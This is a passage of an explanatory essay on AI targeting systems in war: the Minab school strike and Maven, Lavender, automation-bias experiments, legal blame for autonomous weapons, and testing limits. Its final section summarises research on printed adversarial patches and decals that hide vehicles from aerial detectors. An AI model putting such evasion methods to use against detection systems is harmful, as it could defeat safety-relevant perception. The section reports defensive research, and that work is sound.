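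If both accounts are right, nobody was looking for outdated records, because the staff left that task to the software and the company left it to the military.

Two other safeguards were missing. Officials told CNN that senior commanders had received warnings that target information was out of date and set them aside for "expediency", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled it back.

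The Decoder adds that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven during the campaign. It is not publicly known whether Claude had any part in recommending the school. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision.

### The UN finding and the death toll

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its findings on 17 September 2026. It interviewed 73 people for a report that also covers Iran's repression of its own citizens, and it examined satellite images, videos and munitions. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved.

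The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and rejected the idea that a missile had strayed from the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the mission's reasoning, quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence", and the United States acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly. EconoTimes says the mission identified a different war crime, that of making a civilian object the object of an attack.

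The findings are not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media's figure was 168 people, most of them children, according to Gulf News, but 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people, according to KEYT. Among American reports, Michigan Public gave a toll of at least 165 in March, Lawfare 175 or more, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) about 180. The mission's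 and the prosecutor's counts are probably the most accurate because they nearly agree and are the most detailed, although the mission may have drawn on the same local records as the prosecutor.

The Pentagon's review could settle much of this, but it is unpublished. CNN's sources said Central Command received the findings in April. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November, three weeks after the vote, that they were still unreleased. The account of Maven's role therefore depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame software, or Palantir, for their colleagues' mistakes.

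### Who or what failed at Minab?

The missiles worked, and so did Maven if its job was only to process the records it received. On the machine test, a Maven that behaved as Palantir describes would still have recommended the school as a target, but one that behaved as some of the staff expected would have flagged the record and probably saved the children. The test's result depends on whose expectations count, as it did with the drone whose manual warned about snow.

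On the operator test, a careful officer with access to a recent photograph would have prevented the strike. The school had its own website and was active on social media. But Semafor's military sources point out that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare new images with old ones, had little reason to doubt that they were looking at a military site. In a fair test, the careful officer would have the same information and the same few minutes as the reviewers, and might have approved the strike too. The people who could most easily have prevented it were those who had earlier left the analyst's tool unconnected, cut the civilian-harm team, or decided to go ahead despite the warnings.

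This also complicates the mission's finding that "the US" as a whole was reckless, because some people knew more than others. A commander who knew that target records were out of date and ordered strikes on them anyway to save time was reckless, while a planner who never heard the warnings and trusted the database was at most negligent. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that such an attack is a war crime only if it was wilful or indiscriminate, so the difference matters for any individual on trial.

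An outdated record could have led to the same strike without Maven. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI, and Lawfare argues that the real problem is the Defense Department's deeply flawed process for choosing targets. But speed probably made the mistake harder to catch. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check whether a target is legitimate, and that a design flaw can cause outsized problems when software does so much of the work. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

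### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab was one strike, and researchers need to compare many to find out whether targeting software makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi (2026) tried to do this for Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept. Project Maven, the Pentagon program that produced the software, reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Its early algorithms detected people and vehicles in drone footage, a narrower job than that of the system used in Iran. Shabibi compared US strikes before and after that date. Civilian harm increased, and he found no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

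The comparison can't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is still classified, so nobody outside the military can separate strikes that relied on Maven from those that didn't. Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, and US Africa Command's own count of strikes rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. More strikes will usually kill more civilians even if targeting stays equally accurate. For example, if 35 strikes killed 7 civilians and 63 strikes killed 13, deaths would nearly double, but the rate would stay at about one death for every five strikes.

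A stronger study would compare deaths per strike in Somalia with those in a similar conflict where the same rules changed but Maven wasn't used. Until someone does that, the claim that Maven has saved civilians is no better supported than the claim that it has killed them.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that shows how a correct detection can lead to a wrong strike. In 2019, while US forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two of the three men inside. The survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

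If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was treating it as hostile. Without Maven, though, the commander might never have noticed the vehicle.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Lowering the score the army required produced more targets.

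According to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. The army then let officers use the lists without examining why the system had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The system wrongly marked some police and civil defence workers, people who shared a name with a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. The army often bombed the marked men at home, and in the first weeks allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

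The army denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. The same month, The Guardian published *IDF colonel discusses 'data science magic powder' for locating terrorists* (2024), about a February 2023 talk by a senior officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence corps. The officer described a machine-learning tool that starts from known members of a group and looks for other people who resemble them. He said that the army had used such a tool in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the final decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the army's statement that it has no system for predicting who is a militant, but it does not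 show how carefully anyone checked the output in 2023.

In December 2024, the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reported that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October 2023 but said it had acted lawfully. The claims about 20 seconds and a 10% error rate are less well supported because they still come from Abraham's anonymous sources.

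### When does accepting a known error rate become misuse?

Whether an army has a good reason to accept a known error rate depends partly on whether people would do better. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven's image recognition was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. An army that replaced its analysts with the software would be accepting about 40 errors per hundred identifications instead of 16, and would need a very good reason. It would also need a good reason to keep using analysts if the software were as much more accurate than they were.

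The time needed to find the errors matters too. If Abraham's figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list did not belong there. Checking each name for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would have taken about 6,200 hours, or roughly 62 hours for each of a hundred analysts. An army at war could find that time, particularly for junior militants who posed no immediate threat while at home with their families. Outsiders cannot know how many of the errors ten minutes would have caught, and officers who had just seen Hamas kill about 1,200 people may have felt they had no time for longer checks. But the urgency was greatest in the first days, so it is a weaker reason for keeping the short check for weeks.

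A commander who knows the error rate and, without good reason, skips a practical way to reduce it is reckless. Recklessness becomes misuse when the commander knows that the wrong names will lead to deaths that no military gain could justify. Bombing the home of a wrongly identified man brings no military gain and may kill his family. The commander does not know which homes those are, but the commander in the earlier example, who sent drones to search a district full of civilian lorries, also did not know which lorries they would hit. The strongest defence is that the correct names justify the risk of the wrong ones. That defence needs evidence that the army could not have separated them better, and a 20-second check suggests that it made little effort to do so.

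Nobody has published an error rate for the target database used at Minab, and commanders may not have known one. According to CNN's sources, they had been warned that some records were old, but that is much vaguer than a finding that one in ten is wrong. On the public evidence, the decision to go ahead looks like recklessness rather than misuse, because no account suggests that anyone who approved the strike knew a school was there.

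### Experiments on automation bias

Cases like these cannot show how often people defer to a faulty machine, because the errors that reviewers catch go unreported. Experiments can measure this, although few have tested soldiers.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually reliable but failed to mention certain events. They responded correctly to only 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments, which they had been told were always accurate, contradicted it.

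Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*. They ran one experiment with more than a hundred students in a laboratory and another with several hundred people online. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial photographs, each marked as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its mark, and they had to decide from memory whether to fire a missile. After they chose, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, whom a strike might kill, and warned them that the robot could be wrong.

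Its opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decision about 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Deferring was more reasonable than it sounds. Someone who is right 70% of the time should switch to an adviser who is right more often, and the participants could not look at the photographs again to check the robot's advice. The experiment shows that people who cannot check advice may follow it even when it is worthless and they know lives are at stake.

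In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested who is most likely to defer to a machine by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and offering some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also mattered. For armies, the middle group is the most worrying, because a short course on a new system could turn sceptics into people who trust it too much. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no training in the task and no responsibility for the result.

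Medicine provides better evidence about professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and to 46% even among the most experienced.

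A newer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct answer in 7% of cases, and the experts did better overall with the AI than without it. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts may have held to their answers partly because they had formed them before seeing the AI's, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the recommendation first.

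The results range from 7% to about two-thirds and measure somewhat different things, so no single figure describes how much people defer to machines. The rate depends on the task, the reviewer's skill, and whether the reviewer has other evidence.

### How much does a human check help?

Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. If reviewers caught errors as often as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did, novices would remove 2 of the 10 and the most experienced would remove 4 or 5. Reviewers would still approve between 5 and 8 civilian targets. That is an improvement, but it is much less protection than a government implies when it promises that a human makes every decision.

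The gain can disappear if software also increases the number of strikes. An army that prepares 100 targets by hand and gets 5 wrong will make 5 wrong strikes. If software lets it approve 1,000 targets with the same error rate, it will make 50, even though a person still checks every target.

Attention is only part of the problem. At Minab, a reviewer could have studied the target file for an hour and found nothing wrong, because the file itself was wrong and Maven had used the same information. A new satellite photograph or the analyst's note from 2019 would have helped that reviewer, but a warning about automation bias would not. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the computer had the right altitude, and the officer who could have checked it trusted a colleague instead. In both cases, the people deciding did not look at available information that would have exposed the mistake.

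The same applies to a supervisor who can call off an autonomous weapon's attack. A supervisor who sees only the tank-hunting drone's video may be no better than the software at recognising a combine harvester, and will probably be more inclined to see a tank once the software has labelled it one. A report from troops nearby, or a picture from a second drone, would protect the farmer better than another person watching the same video.

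## How does the law assign blame for each kind of harm?

Criminal law punishes people according to what they knew and intended, so it deals better with misuse of an autonomous weapon than with a failure nobody foresaw. Other areas of law can make a state or a company pay without proof that anyone meant harm, but they have gaps too. Courts have barely tested how these laws apply to autonomous weapons. As of May 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or AI targeting software, as the legal scholar Marta Bo noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025).

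### Intent, recklessness and negligence

A court can convict someone of a war crime only if it finds both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind (mens rea). The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to direct attacks "intentionally" against civilians. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that directing such an attack is a crime even if nobody dies.

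Unless another provision says otherwise, Article 30 of the Statute requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". On most readings, knowing that harm might occur is not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the ICC kept to this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. Lawyers still debate whether "intentionally" in the article on war crimes also covers accepting a serious risk.

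Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires that the attack kill or seriously injure someone, but it is less strict about the attacker's state of mind, requiring only that the attacker acted "wilfully". The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) interpreted this word when it tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. Its judgment, *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), holds that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully, but that negligence is not enough. The UN mission that investigated the Minab school strike also used "wilfully" to include recklessness.

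Suppose a tank-hunting drone destroys a bus full of refugees on a snowy road. The commander's liability depends on what he or she knew and wanted:

| The commander | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I, as the ICTY read it |
|---|---|---|
| set the target profile to "any vehicle" in order to kill refugees | War crime | War crime |
| knew that the drone was virtually certain to hit civilian vehicles | Probably a war crime | War crime |
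| had read that the software mistakes buses for tanks in snow, and launched anyway without good reason | Disputed, probably not | War crime |
| should have read that warning but did not | No war crime | Probably no war crime |
| had no warning to read | No war crime | No war crime |

The second commander resembles the one in the earlier example who sent drones to search a district full of civilian lorries, knowing that some wrong strikes were practically certain. A defence lawyer could still argue that the commander directed the attack at tanks. The prosecutor might then charge the commander with launching an attack knowing that it would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, which is another crime under the Rome Statute. A commander who knew of only a 10% chance of hitting a civilian lorry would be much harder to convict under either provision.

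The line between recklessness and negligence is also less clear than it appears in the table. The Galić judgment excludes negligence, but it also requires prosecutors to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. Lawyers usually describe negligence as "should have been aware", so a prosecutor could quote that phrase against the commander who never read the warning.

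Bo has argued that courts should count some risk-taking as intent. According to a summary of her argument, the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), this would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-powered attack. The lower standard would not necessarily make criminals of ordinary commanders, even though every attack near civilians involves some risk. Recklessness covers only risks that people take without good reason, and commanders already have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

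Bo concedes that the change would help only in some cases, because using targeting software affects what people are aware of. An officer whose screen labels the bus a tank may never think about the risk, and nobody can consciously accept a risk they have not noticed. Automation bias can therefore turn what would have been recklessness into negligence or no fault.

Negligent commanders can still be punished under national law. Bo and colleagues note that some states criminalise certain negligent war crimes, while others rely on military discipline. In the United States, ordinary laws on negligent deaths could cover some conduct in war. The commander who skipped the warning might therefore face a court-martial at home but not a trial at the International Criminal Court.

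Failing to stop an autonomous weapon is harder to classify as a war crime than launching one. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that attacks a bus full of civilians instead. Its supervisor might see this and have time to abort, but do nothing because they want the passengers to die. As Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains, Additional Protocol I defines the crime partly by its result, such as a death, which a person can cause by inaction. The Rome Statute prohibits only directing the attack, and its drafters could not agree on a general rule about omissions. The supervisor might therefore be guilty under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute.

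### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they did not order or commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The "should have known" standard makes this the only clear basis for convicting a negligent commander at the ICC.

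Command responsibility works well for misuse. If a drone unit keeps attacking buses on purpose and its general never looks into the reports, a court can convict both the unit's members and the general. The doctrine works badly for an unforeseen failure because it applies only when someone under the general's command has committed a crime. A drone cannot commit a crime because it has no intent, and its operators may have done nothing wrong.

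Some scholars compare the drone itself to a subordinate, which would make the commander answerable for its "crimes". The comparison is weak because punishing offenders is half of a commander's duty under Article 28, and a commander cannot put a drone on trial, only ground it. Bo and colleagues take a more useful suggestion from other scholars, that commanders have a duty to keep up with the technology. A commander who knew that a software update would make the weapon more accurate but did not install it could then be negligent. But that negligence would lead to a conviction under Article 28 only if a human subordinate had committed a crime.

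### State responsibility

A state is responsible for conduct that breaches its international obligations, whether a pilot, a general or a procurement official carried it out. It must stop the breach and make full reparation. No general rule requires proof that anyone was at fault, so state responsibility can cover a chain of small failures for which no individual would be convicted. For example, a state that has joined Additional Protocol I can breach its obligations just by skipping a weapon's legal review.

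There must still be a breach, and states disagree about whether a malfunction is one. A 2021 US paper, quoted by Bo and colleagues, states that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland took the opposite position in 2017, holding that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and harm that their autonomous weapons cause, including through malfunction. The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the law, which forbids making civilians "the object of attack". If a drone hits a bus because its navigation fails, one can argue that nobody made the passengers the object of attack.

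Even if there was a breach, the victims' families usually need a state to bring the claim for them. States sometimes pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down.

### Manufacturer liability

Prosecutors would struggle to convict a weapon's developers of a war crime. The Rome Statute punishes those who help with a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and an engineer who made a mistake had no such purpose. A war crime must also be linked to an armed conflict, and the engineer may have finished the work years before the war began. Bo and colleagues add that different teams often write the software, label the pictures and set the parameters, so it may be unclear whose act contributed to the strike.

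A civil claim for a defective product does not require a criminal purpose, but American law gives arms makers strong defences. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. A maker that did not know of a fault has nothing to disclose, so the ruling protects it best when it did not foresee the failure.

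Courts can also dismiss claims that arise from combat. Relatives of people who died on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis system, but an appeals court dismissed their claims on this ground in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). A contract may still require the maker of a faulty weapon to compensate the army that bought it, but that money does not go to the victims.

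### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned this problem into an argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that killing in war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths. Suppose a weapon that learns from experience attacks people it should have spared. Its programmers could not predict what it would learn, and they may have warned that this could happen. Its commander chose to launch it but did not control which people it attacked, so Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the commander for those deaths. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concludes that if nobody is responsible, it is wrong to use such weapons.

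Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, defines the same gap in legal terms as a case in which an algorithm, or a person relying on one, carries out the act but no human has the mens rea that the crime requires. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that a robot cannot commit a crime, that command responsibility therefore usually fails as well, and that immunities and the cost of suing leave victims little chance of winning a civil case. Rethinking SLIC, a website on international crimes, also links the first two points, noting that without a guilty mind in the "primary perpetrator", there may be no crime for a superior to answer for.

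Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, replies that this excuses the people who deploy the weapon too easily. They know that it may behave in ways they have not foreseen, even if they cannot know exactly what it will do or when. By launching it anyway, they impose that risk on everyone in the area. Similarly, someone who releases a bear in a park is to blame if it bites a visitor, even if nobody could predict which one.

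The reply is convincing for the weapons that worried Sparrow most. The less predictable a weapon is, the clearer it is that its users took a serious risk, and the better their reason for using it has to be. If they had no good reason, they are at fault for launching it, even if they did not choose the victim.

The case for blame is weaker when a weapon has performed well in thorough tests. Any weapon might fail, and Leveringhaus accepts that imposing a risk can be reasonable. If a commander launches a well-tested drone over empty farmland and an undiscovered error sends it into the next valley, the commander took a small risk for a good reason. Blaming the commander for the launch would mean blaming anyone who fires a missile that could malfunction.

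William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders may also assume that the weapons their state issues comply with the law, as long as they respect any limits in the weapon review or the instructions for use. The reviewers are to blame if they ignored poor test results, but no one is to blame if competent reviewers could not have found the fault in the weapon either.

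Alternatively, several people may each have made a small mistake that was harmless by itself. Perhaps a labeller mislabelled some pictures, a tester skipped the snow trials to save a week, and an officer left the warning off the first page of the manual. Together the mistakes may explain the deaths on the bus, but it would be unfair to hold any one of these people responsible for all the deaths. Even a commander who is clearly reckless may go unpunished if the case comes before the ICC, so someone can be morally to blame without being held legally responsible.

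Bo's 2025 essay replies to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, who accepts that some gap exists but doubts that it counts against autonomous weapons. A normally reliable cruise missile may malfunction and kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, and a soldier may sincerely mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. Heller therefore thinks the gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers. Bo answers that the existing gap isn't inevitable, since armies may use the word "mistake" to hide failures they could have prevented. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison, because there are no good statistics on how often human soldiers attack the wrong target. Heller is right that blameless malfunctions already happen, but that is little reason to accept more of them.

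### Paying without proof of fault

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, another law professor, argued that states should be liable for serious violations of IHL that their autonomous weapons commit, even if no individual was to blame. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. She intends compensation to supplement criminal trials.

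The proposal could compensate the families of the people on the bus whichever row of the table applies. It could also make weapons safer. Suppose a $2 million software fix would prevent ten deaths, and compensation is $300,000 per death. If the state always has to pay, leaving the defect in place costs it $3 million, so the fix is worthwhile. If families must first prove fault and only one in ten succeeds, the expected cost falls to $300,000, and a state that cares only about money will not fix the defect.

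One objection to making the state always pay is that low payments could make civilian deaths an affordable running cost. At $50,000 a death, the ten deaths would cost only $500,000, so leaving the fault in place would again be cheaper than fixing it. A government that has paid may also feel less pressure to prosecute anyone.

Other objections are more practical. States would have to agree to the system, and a state that does not regard a malfunction as a violation is unlikely to agree to pay for it. An army that attacks civilians on purpose is even less likely to agree. The rule might also heavily burden a country defending its own towns, where most of its weapons operate near civilians. Families would still have to prove whose drone it was, which gives every army a reason to keep its drones untraceable.

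States sometimes pay for acts they did not order. Leveringhaus mentions Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians. Prosecutors charged him with seventeen murders, and the United States compensated the people affected although he had acted outside the chain of command. A state can therefore pay without admitting fault. Payment currently depends on the state's goodwill, but Crootof would make it a duty.

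### Who gains from each label

Because the consequences differ so much, the people involved have strong reasons to describe the same strike differently. A commander who attacked the bus on purpose would benefit most from calling it a malfunction. Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses people whose mistake of fact meant they lacked the necessary intent or knowledge, such as a commander who thought the drone would attack only tanks.

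Commanders accused of attacking civilians blamed errors long before autonomous weapons existed. According to the ICTY's summary of the Galić judgment, Galić's lawyers attributed civilian casualties partly to "targeting errors and stray bullets". The judges convicted him and said that an attack can be so disproportionate that a court may infer that civilians were the real target. Software makes this defence more believable because people know that software fails, and few judges can tell whether it failed in a given case.

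A manufacturer has the opposite incentive. If the army used the drone in snow against the manual's advice, the maker can call the strike misuse and keep its reputation and contracts. That may well be true, but being able to blame misuse also gives makers a reason to list so many restrictions that any real mission will break one. The state may prefer to call the strike a malfunction, particularly if it takes the American view that a malfunction does not by itself violate IHL.

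The junior operator is often in the worst position. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Bo cites Elish's work on aviation, which found that investigators and the public kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

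The Uber crash in Tempe followed the same pattern. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame because she had not been watching the road, but none of the engineers who programmed the one-second braking pause faced charges.

A commander could blame a drone's supervisor for not pressing the abort button, and the drone's maker could blame the supervisor for ignoring the instructions. But the supervisor may have had only four seconds to act, a blurred picture and no say in the mission or the design. Bo mentions the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier choices in the system made inevitable.

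### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To decide between these accounts, investigators need records of what the machine did and of what people knew. For the strike on the bus, the most useful would be:

- the target profile and the limits on area and time, with the names of those who set and approved them;
- the software version, its test results, and the warnings that reached the commander;
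- the drone's images, match scores and position readings, with any signs of jamming or spoofing;
- what the supervisor's screen showed, whether the link worked, and any attempt to abort.

If the profile was limited to tanks, investigators could run the recorded images through a copy of the same software. If the copy also labels the bus a tank, the error is repeatable, and they should find out whether testers had seen it before and whom they told. If it does not, investigators should look for damage, enemy interference or settings that someone changed afterwards.

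With machine learning, a log can record a match score without explaining why the software produced it. The hope, described by Bo and colleagues, that such records could turn a "black box" into a "glass box" is therefore too optimistic for this kind of software. But a court trying a commander needs to know whether the commander was aware that such errors happened, and it doesn't always need an explanation of the software's output to decide that. Evidence of the commander's awareness is more likely to be in emails, briefings and training records than inside the model.

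Some of the records can be made before the drone takes off. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", based on the documents patients use to set out their wishes for future medical care. Commanders would study the system in simulations and exercises, then state in writing what it may do and on whose authority. This would make it harder to shift responsibility down to the supervisor later. However, people could sign the directive without reading it, and Devitt accepts that it may not fully explain behaviour nobody anticipated.

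The type of investigation also affects which problems are addressed. Criminal investigators look for a guilty person and may close the case if they find none, even if the drones are still flying with the same fault. Safety investigations examine technical performance, and administrative ones can deal with poor training or a missing warning. Bo and colleagues recommend making administrative investigations routine, because harm from autonomous weapons may often come from collective failures rather than one person's crime. They also report criticism that armies' internal inquiries favour military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident separately. Investigators looking at one bus might reasonably find a malfunction, but they probably would not if they looked together at twelve supposed malfunctions that all hit the same community.

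Outside investigators generally depend on the army's cooperation to see this evidence, unless the UN Security Council has ordered the army to provide access. Copies of the logs that the unit could not alter or delete would at least stop a commander from rewriting the recorded settings after a strike.

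## What can engineers prevent?

Engineers can make an autonomous weapon fail less often and limit the harm it does when it fails. They can also make it harder for a thief or a rogue soldier to use. They can do little about misuse by the state or armed group that controls the software.

### What testing can show

Testing under realistic conditions finds faults before they kill anyone and gives commanders an error rate to plan with. But ruling out a rare fault takes a very large number of trials. If a weapon fails each trial with probability p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no failures can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 300 days at 100 trials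 a day. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 in total.

Even that rate may be too high for a large fleet. If each trial is one civilian vehicle and the fleet examines 100,000 of them, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about ten wrong matches.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Thirty thousand video frames of the same field on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 30,000. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had an off-the-shelf image model classify military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time in one video, 88% in another and only 45% in the third, and they link the differences to video quality. Testing the model on only the first two videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

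Many developers start from models trained on civilian pictures because military pictures are scarce. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of such models on 80 new videos of soldiers and vehicles in France and Norway. The best model reached about 29% average precision, a score that reflects both how many objects a model finds and how many of its detections are correct. On a stricter version of the score, no model exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air, which is how a drone often sees its target. The scores somewhat understate the models' ability, since a model lost points if the box it drew around a tank left out the gun barrel. None of these models is a fielded weapon. The study concludes that training on military pictures is still crucial.

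Engineers can run 30,000 simulated trials overnight, but these only show how a weapon behaves in the simulated world. If the programmers left out fog, running more trials won't reveal a fault that fog causes.

Testers can learn more from a model's failures by finding out what they have in common. Alblas and colleagues used a second AI model to group the first model's test images by their surroundings, and a third to describe each group in a few words. If most errors fall in a group labelled "snow, trees", a commander knows which conditions to avoid. The method picked out artificial snow and other distortions that the researchers had added to pictures of dogs. With pictures of military vehicles, the group descriptions overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method is ready to replace human inspection.

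### An enemy who studies the weapon

Trials in clean conditions also reveal little about how a weapon will perform against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patterns designed to hide cars from an aerial detector and placed them on or around real cars. The patterns lowered the detector's confidence outdoors and worked best on the roof. The detector was old and the researchers knew exactly how it worked, but an enemy who has captured a drone and copied its software may have the same knowledge.

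Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, ran a similar experiment using only colours that their printer could reproduce. They detected no effect outdoors, but they calculate that their trial was small enough for the true success rate to be as high as 13.3%. Their simulations had predicted 12.1%, so the decals could have worked as well as predicted without the trial showing it. An army that tested its drone against a few such patterns and saw no errors could likewise miss a real weakness, and the enemy could still design a new pattern afterwards.

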